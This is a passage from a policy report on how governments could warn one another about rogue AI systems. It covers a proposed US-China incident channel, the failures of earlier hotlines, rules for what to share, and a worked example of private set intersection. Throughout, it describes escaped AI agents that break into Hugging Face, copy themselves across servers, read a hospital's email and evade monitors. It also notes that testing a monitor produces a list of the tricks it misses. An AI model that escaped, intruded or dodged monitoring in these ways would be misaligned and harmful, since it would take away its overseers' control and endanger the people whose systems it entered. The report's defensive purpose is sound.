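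The hospital case could serve as a first exercise. The organisers would give Chile the hospital's logs, Finland the hosting records and Canada the developer's files, and tell Malaysia nothing. They would start on a Saturday, because much of the Hugging Face intrusion took place over a weekend. They could add a harmless backup program that resembles the agent, to see whether anyone shuts it down by mistake. The most useful results would be how many hours Finland took to preserve its records and whether anyone called Malaysia. Since all the data would be invented, governments that do not trust one another with real secrets could still take part.

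## Warning a rival: the incident channel between the United States and China

None of the agreements among allies includes China, which has more AI computing power than any country except the United States. In September 2026 the two rivals agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. It is not known to be working yet, and neither government has published rules for using it. Elmgren and Koh have proposed a much more detailed design, and the two countries' earlier hotlines give some idea of how a channel between them can fail.

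### From Beijing in May to Washington in September

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, announced that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The two governments had held only one earlier round of such talks, in Geneva in May 2024.

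The American side emphasised a narrower goal, keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected talks on a "protocol" for this to begin within four to eight weeks, as Elmgren and Koh recount. This was not yet a plan for incident warnings. But in its account of the summit, China called for better use of existing communication channels, including those between the two militaries, as the Washington think tank CSIS notes in *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China*.

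On Sunday 20 September, after talks in New York with the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that Bessent wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers, while Xinhua mentioned only that the two officials had discussed AI issues. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), Beijing had not said whether it accepted, and the negotiators had kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks.

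China's commerce ministry later called this meeting the first AI dialogue held under the two countries' regular trade consultations, as reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 24 September, Xi told Trump at the White House that the two sides could continue the dialogue and jointly guard against AI misuse, according to Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026).

On the afternoon of 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Shortly before midnight, the White House published its list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) on 26 September. The two governments thus announced the channel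 separately, and no signed joint text is known. They also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

### Two versions of the same promise

Each government devoted about three sentences to AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House's version and the one published by the State Council, China's cabinet. The two versions differ in a few words.

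| Point | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

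"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general. The White House announced that both sides had agreed to use it, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, but the State Council kept "AI". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than people. A Chinese duty officer who read the American term that way might conclude that hardly any real incident qualified, so it would help if the two governments agreed in writing that "super intelligence" and "AI" mean the same thing.

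The versions match closely on the channel itself. Both governments promised to establish it, and neither defined what counts as an incident.

### The exchange due in November

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the upcoming leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. According to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Bessent also confirmed the September agreement on a direct line for warnings about serious incidents.

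Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the AI dialogue that month. The governments may have counted the leaders' meeting as the session, or officials may have met without announcing it.

The clearest reported result concerned military AI. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than a November 2024 statement in which Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), does not mention military decisions. It reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for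 AI to remain under human control.

A rule about who may start a military operation does not help one government tell another about an escaped agent. Neither Bessent's reported remarks nor Xinhua's account mentioned the incident channel. The two presidents agreed that their governments would draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, which could include the channel. They disagreed in public about AI policy, as the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) suggests. Their next meeting is due in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

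### What neither government has published

An official on duty would need answers to several questions that the public statements leave open:

- Which incidents call for a notice, and do near misses count?
- Which office sends and receives notices, and does anyone work there at night?
- How soon must a government send a notice, and how soon must the other acknowledge it?
- Must the receiver investigate and reply, and may it tell other countries?

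EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of 17 November, no public information was available on staffing, what qualified as a reportable incident or what should follow an alert. It also summarises Christopher LaRoche's concern, raised in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that without shared criteria for notices and responses, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

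Bessent's descriptions imply two different thresholds for notification. In September, he described the proposal as covering incidents that could affect national security. In November, in EconoTimes' paraphrase, either government would notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. That wording puts the responsibility for notifying on the country where the developer is based.

That would be a serious gap for rogue systems. If a Chinese cloud company had found OpenAI's agents on its servers in mid-July, before anyone knew whose they were, Chinese officials would have had no reason to think a Chinese model was involved. They would not have had to send anything, even though they held evidence that American investigators lacked. A better rule would cover whatever a government finds on its own territory, no matter who built the model.

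### The design from IAPS

Elmgren and Koh wrote their proposal after the Beijing summit, while the dialogue was still being arranged. They begin by arguing that existing channels lack speed, technical expertise, agreed procedures, and resilience when relations deteriorate. The leaders' hotline and the Defense Telephone Link between the two defence ministries connect senior people who may not be able to judge the implications of a theft of model weights, and there are no shared definitions for AI incidents to help them.

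The proposed channel would be bilateral because the United States and China lead in frontier AI, and each additional party would make coordination harder and bring its own political agenda. It would be voluntary and limited to communication, with no enforceable commitments and no advantage for either side. These terms would make it easier to join, but would also allow a government to stay silent about its worst incident without breaking any promise.

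Civilian agencies would run the channel, because military contacts seem especially likely to break down during political disputes. Officials would use it to send technical facts, and leave attribution, intelligence and arguments about AI governance to other forums. The two governments would formally recognise the channel, fund it over the long term and provide for its renewal. They could later widen its scope or admit other countries.

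Elmgren and Koh also want officials to use the channel regularly when nothing is wrong. This would keep staff and equipment ready and teach each side what an ordinary message from the other looks like. In the full title of their article, Kelly and colleagues similarly call for "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis.

A three-tier framework would determine when and how officials use the channel. It draws on the Frontier Model Forum's distinctions, so the tiers probably correspond to routine exchange, notices about particular incidents, and contact during an emergency. For example, technical staff might compare detection methods every month. If an agent escaped from a laboratory in Shanghai, China could send the United States a notice with the addresses to search for. If copies were then running in both countries, staff could stay in touch while each government dealt with the copies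 on its own territory. The channel carries only communication, so neither government would have to act jointly with the other.

Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department host the American end of the channel, supported by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American AI safety institute. The State Department has a new Bureau of Emerging Threats and long experience of running a channel with Moscow. CAISI has agreements to test models from the major American developers before release, and is the government's main point of contact with them. On the Chinese side, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the leading AI regulator. The ministry has the diplomats but lacks technical expertise. The Cyberspace Administration oversees security assessments of AI models, and its close links to the political leadership could let a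 notice reach experts without passing through many layers of hierarchy.

The Cyberspace Administration of China is both a state body and an organ of the Communist Party, and Elmgren and Koh recommend that it take part only in its state capacity. They also consider making it the lead host, because a foreign ministry might take too long to pass on a technical message.

Treasury Secretary Bessent has instead led the actual talks for the United States, opposite a Chinese vice premier, and China's commerce ministry treats AI as part of the trade consultations. These officials meet often and have their presidents' attention, but the arrangement exposes the channel to tariff disputes. In September the leaders extended their trade truce by only two months, and its future depends on the meeting in Miami. Whoever negotiates the channel, the office that runs it should be able to keep working if the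 truce ends.

| Feature | Elmgren and Koh's proposal | Public position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Formal recognition, with provisions for renewal | Two parallel announcements |
| Hosts | State Department with CAISI; Ministry of Foreign Affairs with the Cyberspace Administration | Not announced |
| Obligation to send a notice | None | Not stated |
| Trigger | A discrete event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response | "Serious" incidents, not defined |
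| Content | Technical facts, without attribution | Not stated |
| Use in quiet times | Regular exchanges | A separate dialogue, with the next exchange due in November |

The preview describes its recommendations as provisional and promises a full report. IAPS has since published Godek and Elmgren's overlapping proposal for a US-China dialogue on AI risks and incidents, but it is not clear whether this is the promised report. The preview is still the fuller public account of who might run the channel and why.

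### Hotlines that nobody answered

Elmgren and Koh's strongest evidence is the record of existing hotlines. Calls on the hotline between Beijing and Washington went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan Island in 2001.

The Defense Telephone Link has worked little better. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, China cancelled several related military dialogues. It never formally suspended the link, but the link became unusable in practice. It also went unused in 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. Even when relations are good, either side has to give 48 hours' notice to set up a call, whereas the agents at Hugging Face spread in less than 13 hours.

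Four episodes are too few to show how often such channels fail, and successful calls may have attracted less attention. In all four, the governments were already in a political dispute, and refusing to talk was a way of showing displeasure. An escaped agent might be different, because both governments could be its victims. But if an American company's agent broke into a Chinese bank, it could easily start a similar dispute.

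The record also supports civilian hosts less than the proposal suggests. In August 2022 China suspended talks with the United States on climate change and cooperation against illegal drugs, neither mainly a military matter. Elmgren and Koh concede that no channel between the two countries is immune to political shocks.

They look to the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers for a better model. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create these in 1987, and staff in each capital exchange written notices about events such as missile launches. The American centre has a director from the State Department and a deputy who is a senior military officer, traditionally from the Air Force. An "AI Risk Reduction Center" could copy this arrangement, with a deputy from CAISI in place of the officer.

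These centres avoid two of the hotlines' weaknesses. Their staff send written messages in set formats, so communication does not depend on a minister being willing to answer the telephone. Because they exchange notices routinely, each side would notice if the other stopped. A narrow exchange can also outlast a more ambitious one. When Russia suspended its participation in the New START arms control treaty in 2023, it stopped most of the notices that the treaty required but said it would continue to announce missile launches under a 1988 agreement.

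The nuclear notices are an imperfect comparison because agreements require both sides to send them, whereas the AI channel would be voluntary. A government also knows about its own missile launches in advance, but it may learn of an escaped agent from news reports. The two governments would have to create routine messages for the AI channel themselves, perhaps by sharing test results and lists of software flaws that agents have exploited.

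### How Chinese officials and analysts see the talks

Chinese views range from hopeful to suspicious. An analysis published by Fudan University (2026) after the Beijing summit called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising, and credited the leaders with bringing the subject into a more pragmatic dialogue. ABC News reported that Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press in September that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". Xiao of Tsinghua University favours emergency contact points, which are close to what the governments have now promised.

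Others doubted Washington's motives. Before the September summit, Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators believed the Trump administration had asked for AI talks because it feared losing the AI race, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. They expected Washington to tighten its technology controls whatever the two sides agreed.

Officials in Beijing want the talks to cover more than emergencies. In October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, called on both countries to "not only guard against risks" but also discuss global rules and standards, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), Guo Jiakun supports the United Nations as the main forum for AI governance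 and describes the dialogue with the United States as integral to a "constructive" relationship.

If Beijing regards contact on AI as an expression of good relations, it has a reason to cut even a narrow technical channel when relations worsen, which is when a misunderstanding would be most dangerous. It would be safer to give the channel to a small office with its own budget, which could keep exchanging messages even if the broader dialogue stopped.

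### What China might want in return

China has sought concessions for joining earlier bilateral mechanisms, so it is reasonable to fear that it will do so again. Elmgren and Koh think the best safeguard against this is for both governments to feel equally threatened, and they see signs that this is starting to happen. Anthropic's limited release of its Mythos model alarmed officials in Washington and also worried Chinese specialists. Xi has called for early-warning and emergency-response systems, and has recently singled out "technological loss of control".

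Events since then are mildly encouraging. China accepted the American proposal within a week, although the negotiators had left chip controls out. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Three days later, Xi still asked for closer coordination on AI safety. But outsiders cannot see what else the negotiators traded, and China has not yet had to spend money or disclose anything. If its leaders believe the commentators who say that the United States needs these talks more than China does, they may still demand concessions when the details are discussed.

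### What a notice would give away

A notice about an escaped agent could reveal to a rival that an American laboratory has a model capable of escaping, which of its safeguards failed, and how closely the government watches its companies. Some officials will think this is too much to disclose. In the same interview in which he praised the military agreement, Treasury Secretary Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, AsiaOne reported.

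The usual response is to share less information. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could hinder progress. A first notice could list server addresses and times without naming the model or describing how it escaped.

This works less well when the detail that is dangerous to share is also the one the other government needs. If an agent escaped through an unknown flaw in widely used software, China could not protect its own networks without learning about the flaw, and its intelligence services could then use it against others. No channel removes that dilemma, and staying silent is also risky, because Chinese analysts who saw strange traffic arriving from American computers would have to guess what it was and might mistake it for an attack.

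### Having something to send

Another objection is that neither government monitors its own developers well enough. OpenAI did not identify its agents as the Hugging Face intruders until a week after the attack ended, so the US government could hardly have told China about them sooner. Gaps in California's and China's reporting rules could also keep news of an escape from reaching either government. Officials might then wrongly take silence on the channel to mean that nothing had happened.

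Elmgren and Koh argue against waiting for domestic reporting to mature, because AI risks are growing quickly and a channel takes time to negotiate. Their argument is stronger if the two governments can also use the channel to ask questions. A Chinese official who found an unexplained agent on a server in Shenzhen could ask whether American developers recognised an address, even if China's own reporting system had produced no reports. CAISI would only have to call a handful of companies to answer.

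The two governments could also start using the channel before they agree on what counts as an incident. Each could send the other a test message every week, at varying hours, and record how long the reply took. Within a few months they would know whether anyone answers at night, whether the translations are accurate, and whether messages still get through during a dispute over chips.

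## Protecting what is shared

A notice about a rogue AI system can cause harm, because the details that help another government recognise the system may also help a thief, a competitor or the system itself. Governments can reduce this risk by changing what they send, who receives it and when, but most of these changes also make the notice less useful.

### Six ways a notice can do damage

A notice may show others how to make a model dangerous. Testers often need particular prompts and tools to bring out a model's full abilities, and someone with bad intentions could use the same ones. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, describe a harmless example, in which telling models to "think step by step" improved their results on many tasks so much that some reasoning models now run with that instruction built in.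 If British testers found the wording and tools that led a model to copy itself to another computer, their government could report how often the model succeeded and withhold the wording and tools. This would give only partial protection because, as Thurnherr (2025) points out in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, leaked test results can steer rivals towards research they had not thought promising.

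In the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents exploited an unpatched flaw in JFrog's software. If a government had described the flaw to 30 others on the day JFrog learned of it, a leak from any of them could have given attackers a way into other companies that used the software. It would have been safer to tell JFrog first, advise the other governments to restrict access to the affected service, and send the technical description once a fix was ready. The sender should also set a date for sending the description even if there is still no fix, because the agents may already be using the flaw elsewhere.

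Developers worry about trade secrets because the complete log of an escaped agent may reveal how they train models or connect them to tools. Thurnherr warns that if an institute shares such information too widely, companies may withhold anything the law does not require them to provide, and the institute may not know what to ask for. Besides relying on legal confidentiality, a government could agree with each developer in advance on which fields the government may always share, such as times and server addresses. For anything else, the developer could have two hours to mark secrets in the draft notice but could not block it.

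Intelligence agencies have a similar worry about their sources. Suppose an agency intercepts a message showing that a machine in Malaysia controls copies of an agent elsewhere. A notice to Malaysia with the exact time and wording of the message would reveal which communications the agency can read. The agency could look for the machine in public hosting records and base the notice on those. If the machine wasn't listed, the agency could send its address and an approximate date, although Malaysian officials would then have less to check.

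In the hospital case from Chile, the files that the intruder copied to Finland contain patients' records, and the intruder's requests to the inference provider may quote from them. Finnish investigators need the times, sizes and destinations of the transfers, but not the diagnoses. Chile could send only the technical fields and keep the full logs at the hospital, where staff could answer questions about them. Replacing names with codes would protect patients less, because a rare illness and a date of admission may be enough to identify someone in a small town.

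Finally, the rogue system or the person operating it may learn what investigators have noticed. The intruder in Chile has administrator accounts, so it can probably read the hospital's email. It could learn from a warning sent there which servers to abandon. Officials should discuss such a case by telephone or on computers not connected to the hospital's network. They could also agree on a time for Finland and Malaysia to isolate their machines together, so that the copies in one country have no time to react to a shutdown in the other. This secrecy should last hours or days at most, because other hospitals remain exposed in the meantime. Public reports need some care even after an incident ends, since developers may train later models on text that describes how investigators caught an earlier one.

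### What to share by default, case by case or only under high trust

Thurnherr's paper offers a way to sort information before an emergency. It concerns the AI safety institutes of the United Kingdom and the United States, which have better access to leading developers than most other members of the international network. For any item that seems worth sharing, officials ask whether it could include a company's proprietary information, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or increase risks to national security.

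| Group | Answers to the two questions | Thurnherr's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Share by default ("No Brainers") | "No" to both | Lessons from running an institute; standards for testing and risk management; testing software; definitions of an AI incident |
| Decide case by case ("Gray Area") | "Unclear" to at least one, "yes" to neither | Early safety research; test results on released models; forecasts of capabilities; detailed testing methods |
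| Share only under high trust | "Yes" to at least one | Test results before a model's release; access to unreleased models; model weights; reports of cyber incidents at leading developers |

Institutes would keep high-trust information out of the network for now, but might give it to a particular ally. Thurnherr argues that sharing the rest can build agreement on risks, trust between institutes, and the capacity of smaller ones. But if institutes use sharing to avoid all duplication, they may end up depending on one method that nobody else has checked. A rogue agent able to evade the monitor in Canada could then evade the same monitor in Malaysia.

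Under the framework, an agent's escape from a leading developer would often count as a cyber incident, so the network would not normally receive the report, even when the warning is urgent. Thurnherr argues that a detailed report could expose the developer's weaknesses and make it easier to steal a model, but accepts that institutes could share less detailed reports and recommends that future work divide the categories more finely. Officials can do this by sorting each fact in a notice separately.

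The two questions also barely cover patients, intelligence sources or an agent that might read the notice. It would help to add a third question, about who could be harmed if the agent, its operator or the public saw the item today. The table applies all three questions to six items that governments might hold after detecting a rogue system.

| Item | Group | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A blank notice form with agreed definitions | By default | It contains no secrets and works only if everyone uses it |
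| Addresses of servers that a suspected agent is using | By default, to official contact points | They do not help anyone build a model, and any country may find the same agent |
| Test results showing that a released model tries to copy itself | Case by case | Other governments need the finding, but the details may show how to cause the behaviour |
| The exact rule by which a monitor flags the agent's traffic | Case by case | Others could search with it, but the agent could also learn to avoid it |
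| The developer's complete logs of the escape | High trust | They may contain trade secrets, personal data and working attack methods |
| An unpatched flaw that the agent used | High trust until a fix is available | Anyone who learns of the flaw can use it |

The decision to share server addresses is the most open to dispute, because a leak could prompt the agent to move. But a government cannot search for addresses it does not have, and an agent that moves has to rent or break into new machines, which may leave new traces. The sender can delay sharing the addresses by a few hours if it is preparing a joint shutdown, and can delay publishing them for longer.

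If details of an unpatched flaw stay within the high-trust group, most countries would have to follow advice such as "disconnect this service tonight" without knowing the reason. That seems acceptable for a few days but not for months, so each item should have a review date. A description of the flaw can go to everyone once a fix is available. Thurnherr likewise treats pre-release test results as easier to share after the model's release.

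### What rivals can work on together

Bucknall and colleagues consider the harder case of cooperation between rivals such as the United States and China. They identify four risks of joint work on AI safety. It could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, or expose secrets about other technology, such as the defences of a national network. It could also let a rival plant a hidden weakness in something that both sides use.

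They then consider how far these risks apply to four areas of technical work:

| Area | Main danger | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Verification, such as confirming how much computing power a developer used | Inspectors may see sensitive equipment; a rival may hide a backdoor in the checking tool | Among the easier areas |
| Shared protocols, including standards for AI incidents | States may promote rules that favour themselves | Among the easier areas |
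| Infrastructure, such as shared computers and testing software | A rival may misuse or tamper with it | Harder |
| Methods for evaluating models | They may reveal how to draw out dangerous abilities | Harder |

Protocols carry little risk because they mostly record what both sides already know. Verification can often be limited to confirming a claim one side has already made. This suggests that the United States and China could safely begin the incident channel by agreeing on what counts as an incident and who must be told what. Notices about real incidents would carry more risk.

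A precedent for going further dates from the early 1960s, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Both countries benefited from a lower risk of accidental escalation, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive details of the weapons. A reliable way to cut off an escaped agent's access might be similar, if a government could explain it without describing the model.

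Bucknall and colleagues also think that rivals could jointly evaluate the systems that monitor and control AI, without the same risks as evaluating the models themselves. This is more doubtful for rogue-AI detection. A thorough test of a monitor produces a list of the tricks it misses, which would help anyone planning to use an agent against its owner. Rivals could reduce this risk by testing openly available monitors that neither government relies on.

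Bucknall and colleagues compare the risks of cooperation, not the benefits, and do not advise against working on the harder areas. In an emergency, a government might reasonably share a sensitive test result because withholding it would be more dangerous.

### Labels and the removal of detail

The simplest protection is a label stating how widely the receiver may share a message. Cybersecurity teams commonly use the Traffic Light Protocol, which the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) maintains. Among the basic labels, RED limits information to specific participants, AMBER to their organisations and GREEN to their community, while CLEAR allows full disclosure (SecurityWeek, *CISA Issues Guidance on Transitioning to TLP 2.0*, 2022). The current version adds AMBER+STRICT, which keeps information inside the receiving organisation. Under FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*,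 the sender may add further restrictions, and a receiver who wants to share more widely must ask for explicit permission.

Traffic Light Protocol labels are quick to use and already familiar. The US government follows them, according to The White House's *Federal Government Use of the Traffic Light Protocol* (2024). But they depend on good faith. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2022) notes that they are not legally binding, unlike formal classification. They are therefore better suited to governments that expect to work together again than to rivals that may be looking for an advantage.

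Governments would also have to settle what counts as an "organisation". If Finland's cybersecurity agency receives a notice marked AMBER+STRICT, it is unclear whether the agency may tell the Finnish police, let alone the hosting company whose machines it needs to examine. The sender could avoid this by naming the bodies that may see the notice.

Sharing labels also don't cover what the receiver may do with the information, so some security teams use a second set of labels, called the Permissible Actions Protocol. At the most restrictive level, the receiver may search its own stored logs but must do nothing that an outsider could detect. At a looser level, it may block traffic or contact the suspicious machine. The distinction is important when dealing with a rogue agent, because an analyst who connects to a server just to check whether it is running could alert the agent.

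A more reliable protection is to leave out details that the receiver does not need, because the receiver cannot leak what it never received. The Open Skies Treaty applies this principle to aerial photography. Bucknall and colleagues explain that countries may fly over one another's territory only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution, and that the observed country may inspect the aircraft before the flight. A notice can likewise be less precise, for example by giving the day of a transfer instead of the second, or the type of software instead of the version.

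Before leaving out a detail, the sender should ask whether the receiver would act differently if it had it. Finland needs a server's exact address to find the server, but can preserve its records without knowing the model's name. Removing a name also gives less protection when there are few candidates. A notice about "a large developer in California" whose new model left a cyber test on a certain date might identify the company to anyone who follows the industry.

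### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

Governments can also separate a fact from the method behind it, giving the fact and some advice to a wide group and the technical explanation to a small group through a more secure channel. In December 2026, the US government and two AI companies used this kind of approach for a sensitive discovery about encryption. Researchers were deliberately testing unreleased models, and the discovery did not concern a rogue system. The companies' account contains no sign that a model acted without permission.

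In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The companies restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers. The companies now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027.

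*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had already learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. On 3 December its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms in current use, but declined to name them. It is not public how much technical detail the British received or whether other governments also heard in advance.

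US authorities had warned the public on 2 December, in a joint statement published by the National Security Agency (NSA), that companies had made discoveries affecting some current cryptography, but they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods.

This arrangement gave defenders a way to act without making an attack public, but it also caused confusion. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes seemingly mixed messages that left even cybersecurity experts unsure how serious the threat was. Two days before the official warning, Anthropic had published unrelated research on a theoretical attack against the newer standards, and rumours were already circulating about AI and encryption. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged, while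 shares in cybersecurity companies soared. The companies and the government coordinated their public statements on 5 December, three days after the warning. It would have been better to have the common wording ready before the warning went out.

Withholding the method did not stop people from guessing. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA's guidance told operators to find and remove several kinds of encryption, including some that websites widely use. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the guidance's choice of algorithms that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves, a common basis for internet encryption. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him that one such curve, P-256, was broken in the cryptographer's sense of the word. Neither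 account has official confirmation, but they show that people can work backwards from a remedy to part of the secret. Likewise, a notice telling every hospital to block a particular program would reveal to an agent which of its tools investigators had found.

Soghoian criticises the secrecy more generally. The US standards agency, NIST, named no affected algorithms, and he understands that the experts who know the details have had to promise silence. He fears that panic will push organisations into a rushed upgrade that costs more and disrupts important systems. Those are serious drawbacks, but publishing the method could have helped attackers before organisations had time to change their encryption. A middle option would have been to brief more independent cryptographers and let them comment publicly on how urgent the problem was.

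Secrecy also affects whether companies will report again. Soghoian cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed rules for future work, including security clearances and a "first look" at findings. Even if those restrictions were justified, a developer that expected reporting to halt its research would have a reason to delay its next report. Governments that want early warnings should explain in advance what they may do with them.

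Findings can still be shared openly when the immediate danger is low. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) publicly described an attack on a proposed digital signature scheme and another on a weakened version of a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. The different treatment in December is consistent with judging each discovery by the harm it could cause, rather than keeping all AI discoveries in cryptography secret.

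In the December case, organisations already had a replacement for the vulnerable encryption, so they could protect themselves without understanding the attack. There may be no such remedy for an escaped agent, and other governments might need to know how it got out before they could stop it from doing the same on their networks. They would also have less time, because an agent can spread within hours, whereas organisations can change their encryption over months.

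### Comparing two lists without showing them

Sometimes two governments only need to know whether they have found the same thing. Finland and Canada might each have a list of suspicious servers that they are reluctant to share. Private set intersection is a family of cryptographic methods that lets them find the entries they have in common without revealing the rest.

One version turns every entry into a number by a public rule. Each government then disguises the numbers by raising them to a secret power and keeping the remainder after division by an agreed prime number. Each list goes through both disguises, and the order makes no difference:

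(*x*<sup>*a*</sup>)<sup>*b*</sup> = (*x*<sup>*b*</sup>)<sup>*a*</sup>

Here *x* is the number for a server, *a* is Finland's secret power and *b* is Canada's. If a server is on both lists, it ends up as the same disguised number on each.

In a small example, Finland's list contains servers nicknamed Birch, Cedar and Maple, and Canada's contains Cedar, Oak and Willow. The two countries agree on the prime 47. Finland's secret power is 3 and Canada's is 5. Birch starts as the number 4, so Finland calculates 4<sup>3</sup> = 64, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 47.

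| List | Server | Starting number | After the owner's disguise | After both disguises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | Birch | 4 | 17 | 34 |
| Finland | Cedar | 2 | 8 | **9** |
| Finland | Maple | 7 | 14 | 3 |
| Canada | Cedar | 2 | 32 | **9** |
| Canada | Oak | 16 | 6 | 28 |
| Canada | Willow | 18 | 27 | 37 |

The exchange has four steps:

1. Finland sends 17, 8 and 14 to Canada.
2. Canada applies its own disguise and returns 34, 9 and 3 in the same order.
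3. Canada also sends its own disguised numbers, 32, 6 and 27, in random order.
4. Finland applies its disguise to these and gets 9, 28 and 37.

The number 9 appears in both results. It is second in the list Canada returned, so Finland knows the match is Cedar and can tell Canada. Finland has not learned that Canada is watching Oak and Willow, and Canada has not learned about Birch and Maple. With numbers this small, either side could find the other's secret power by trying a few possibilities. Real systems use numbers so large that this should be impractical.

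The method still leaks some information. Each government learns how many entries are on the other's list, unless the other adds dummy entries. A match also reveals that the other government knows about that server, which might be an intelligence secret. A dishonest participant could fill its list with guesses to find out what the other is watching, or learn the result and then refuse to share it. Canada can limit guessing by restricting the length of the lists and the number of comparisons. If Canada returned Finland's numbers in random order, Finland would learn only that there was one match, which might be enough to justify a conversation between senior officials.

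The comparison also finds a match only if the two entries are identical. Hosting companies reassign addresses, so Finland and Canada should pair each address with a date and use the same format in both lists. Otherwise, they could miss a real match or find a false one between two unrelated customers who rented the same machine a month apart.

Plain hashing, a seemingly simpler method, would protect the lists poorly because server addresses are easy to guess. A hash function turns an entry into a fixed-length fingerprint that is hard to reverse directly, and the two governments could exchange fingerprints and look for matches. But the older and still common type of internet address has 2<sup>32</sup> possible values, or about 4.3 billion. A computer that calculates a billion fingerprints a second could try them all in just over four seconds and recover every address of this type on the other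 government's list. Adding a secret word before hashing would keep outsiders from doing this, but both governments would need the word to make their fingerprints comparable, so either could still recover the other's list. In private set intersection, Canada cannot test guesses against Finland's list in this way because it does not know Finland's secret power.

Many practical versions of the method use elliptic curves instead of ordinary remainders. If the unconfirmed accounts of the December discovery are right, some of those curves may be weaker than their users believed, and a government that had kept copies of the disguised lists might eventually be able to unmask them. Governments setting up such a system now should choose a version that uses post-quantum methods, and leave out any entry whose exposure years later would still endanger a source.

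## Judging a warning and getting governments to send one

A government that receives a notice about a rogue AI system has to decide how far to believe it. The notice may be true, mistaken, incomplete or deceptive. A state might, for instance, pass off its own hacking operation as an escaped agent. The sending government has to decide whether to give notice at all, because doing so can lose the country business, expose its secrets and damage its reputation, and the government may expect to do better by keeping quiet.

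### Five checks, starting with the sender

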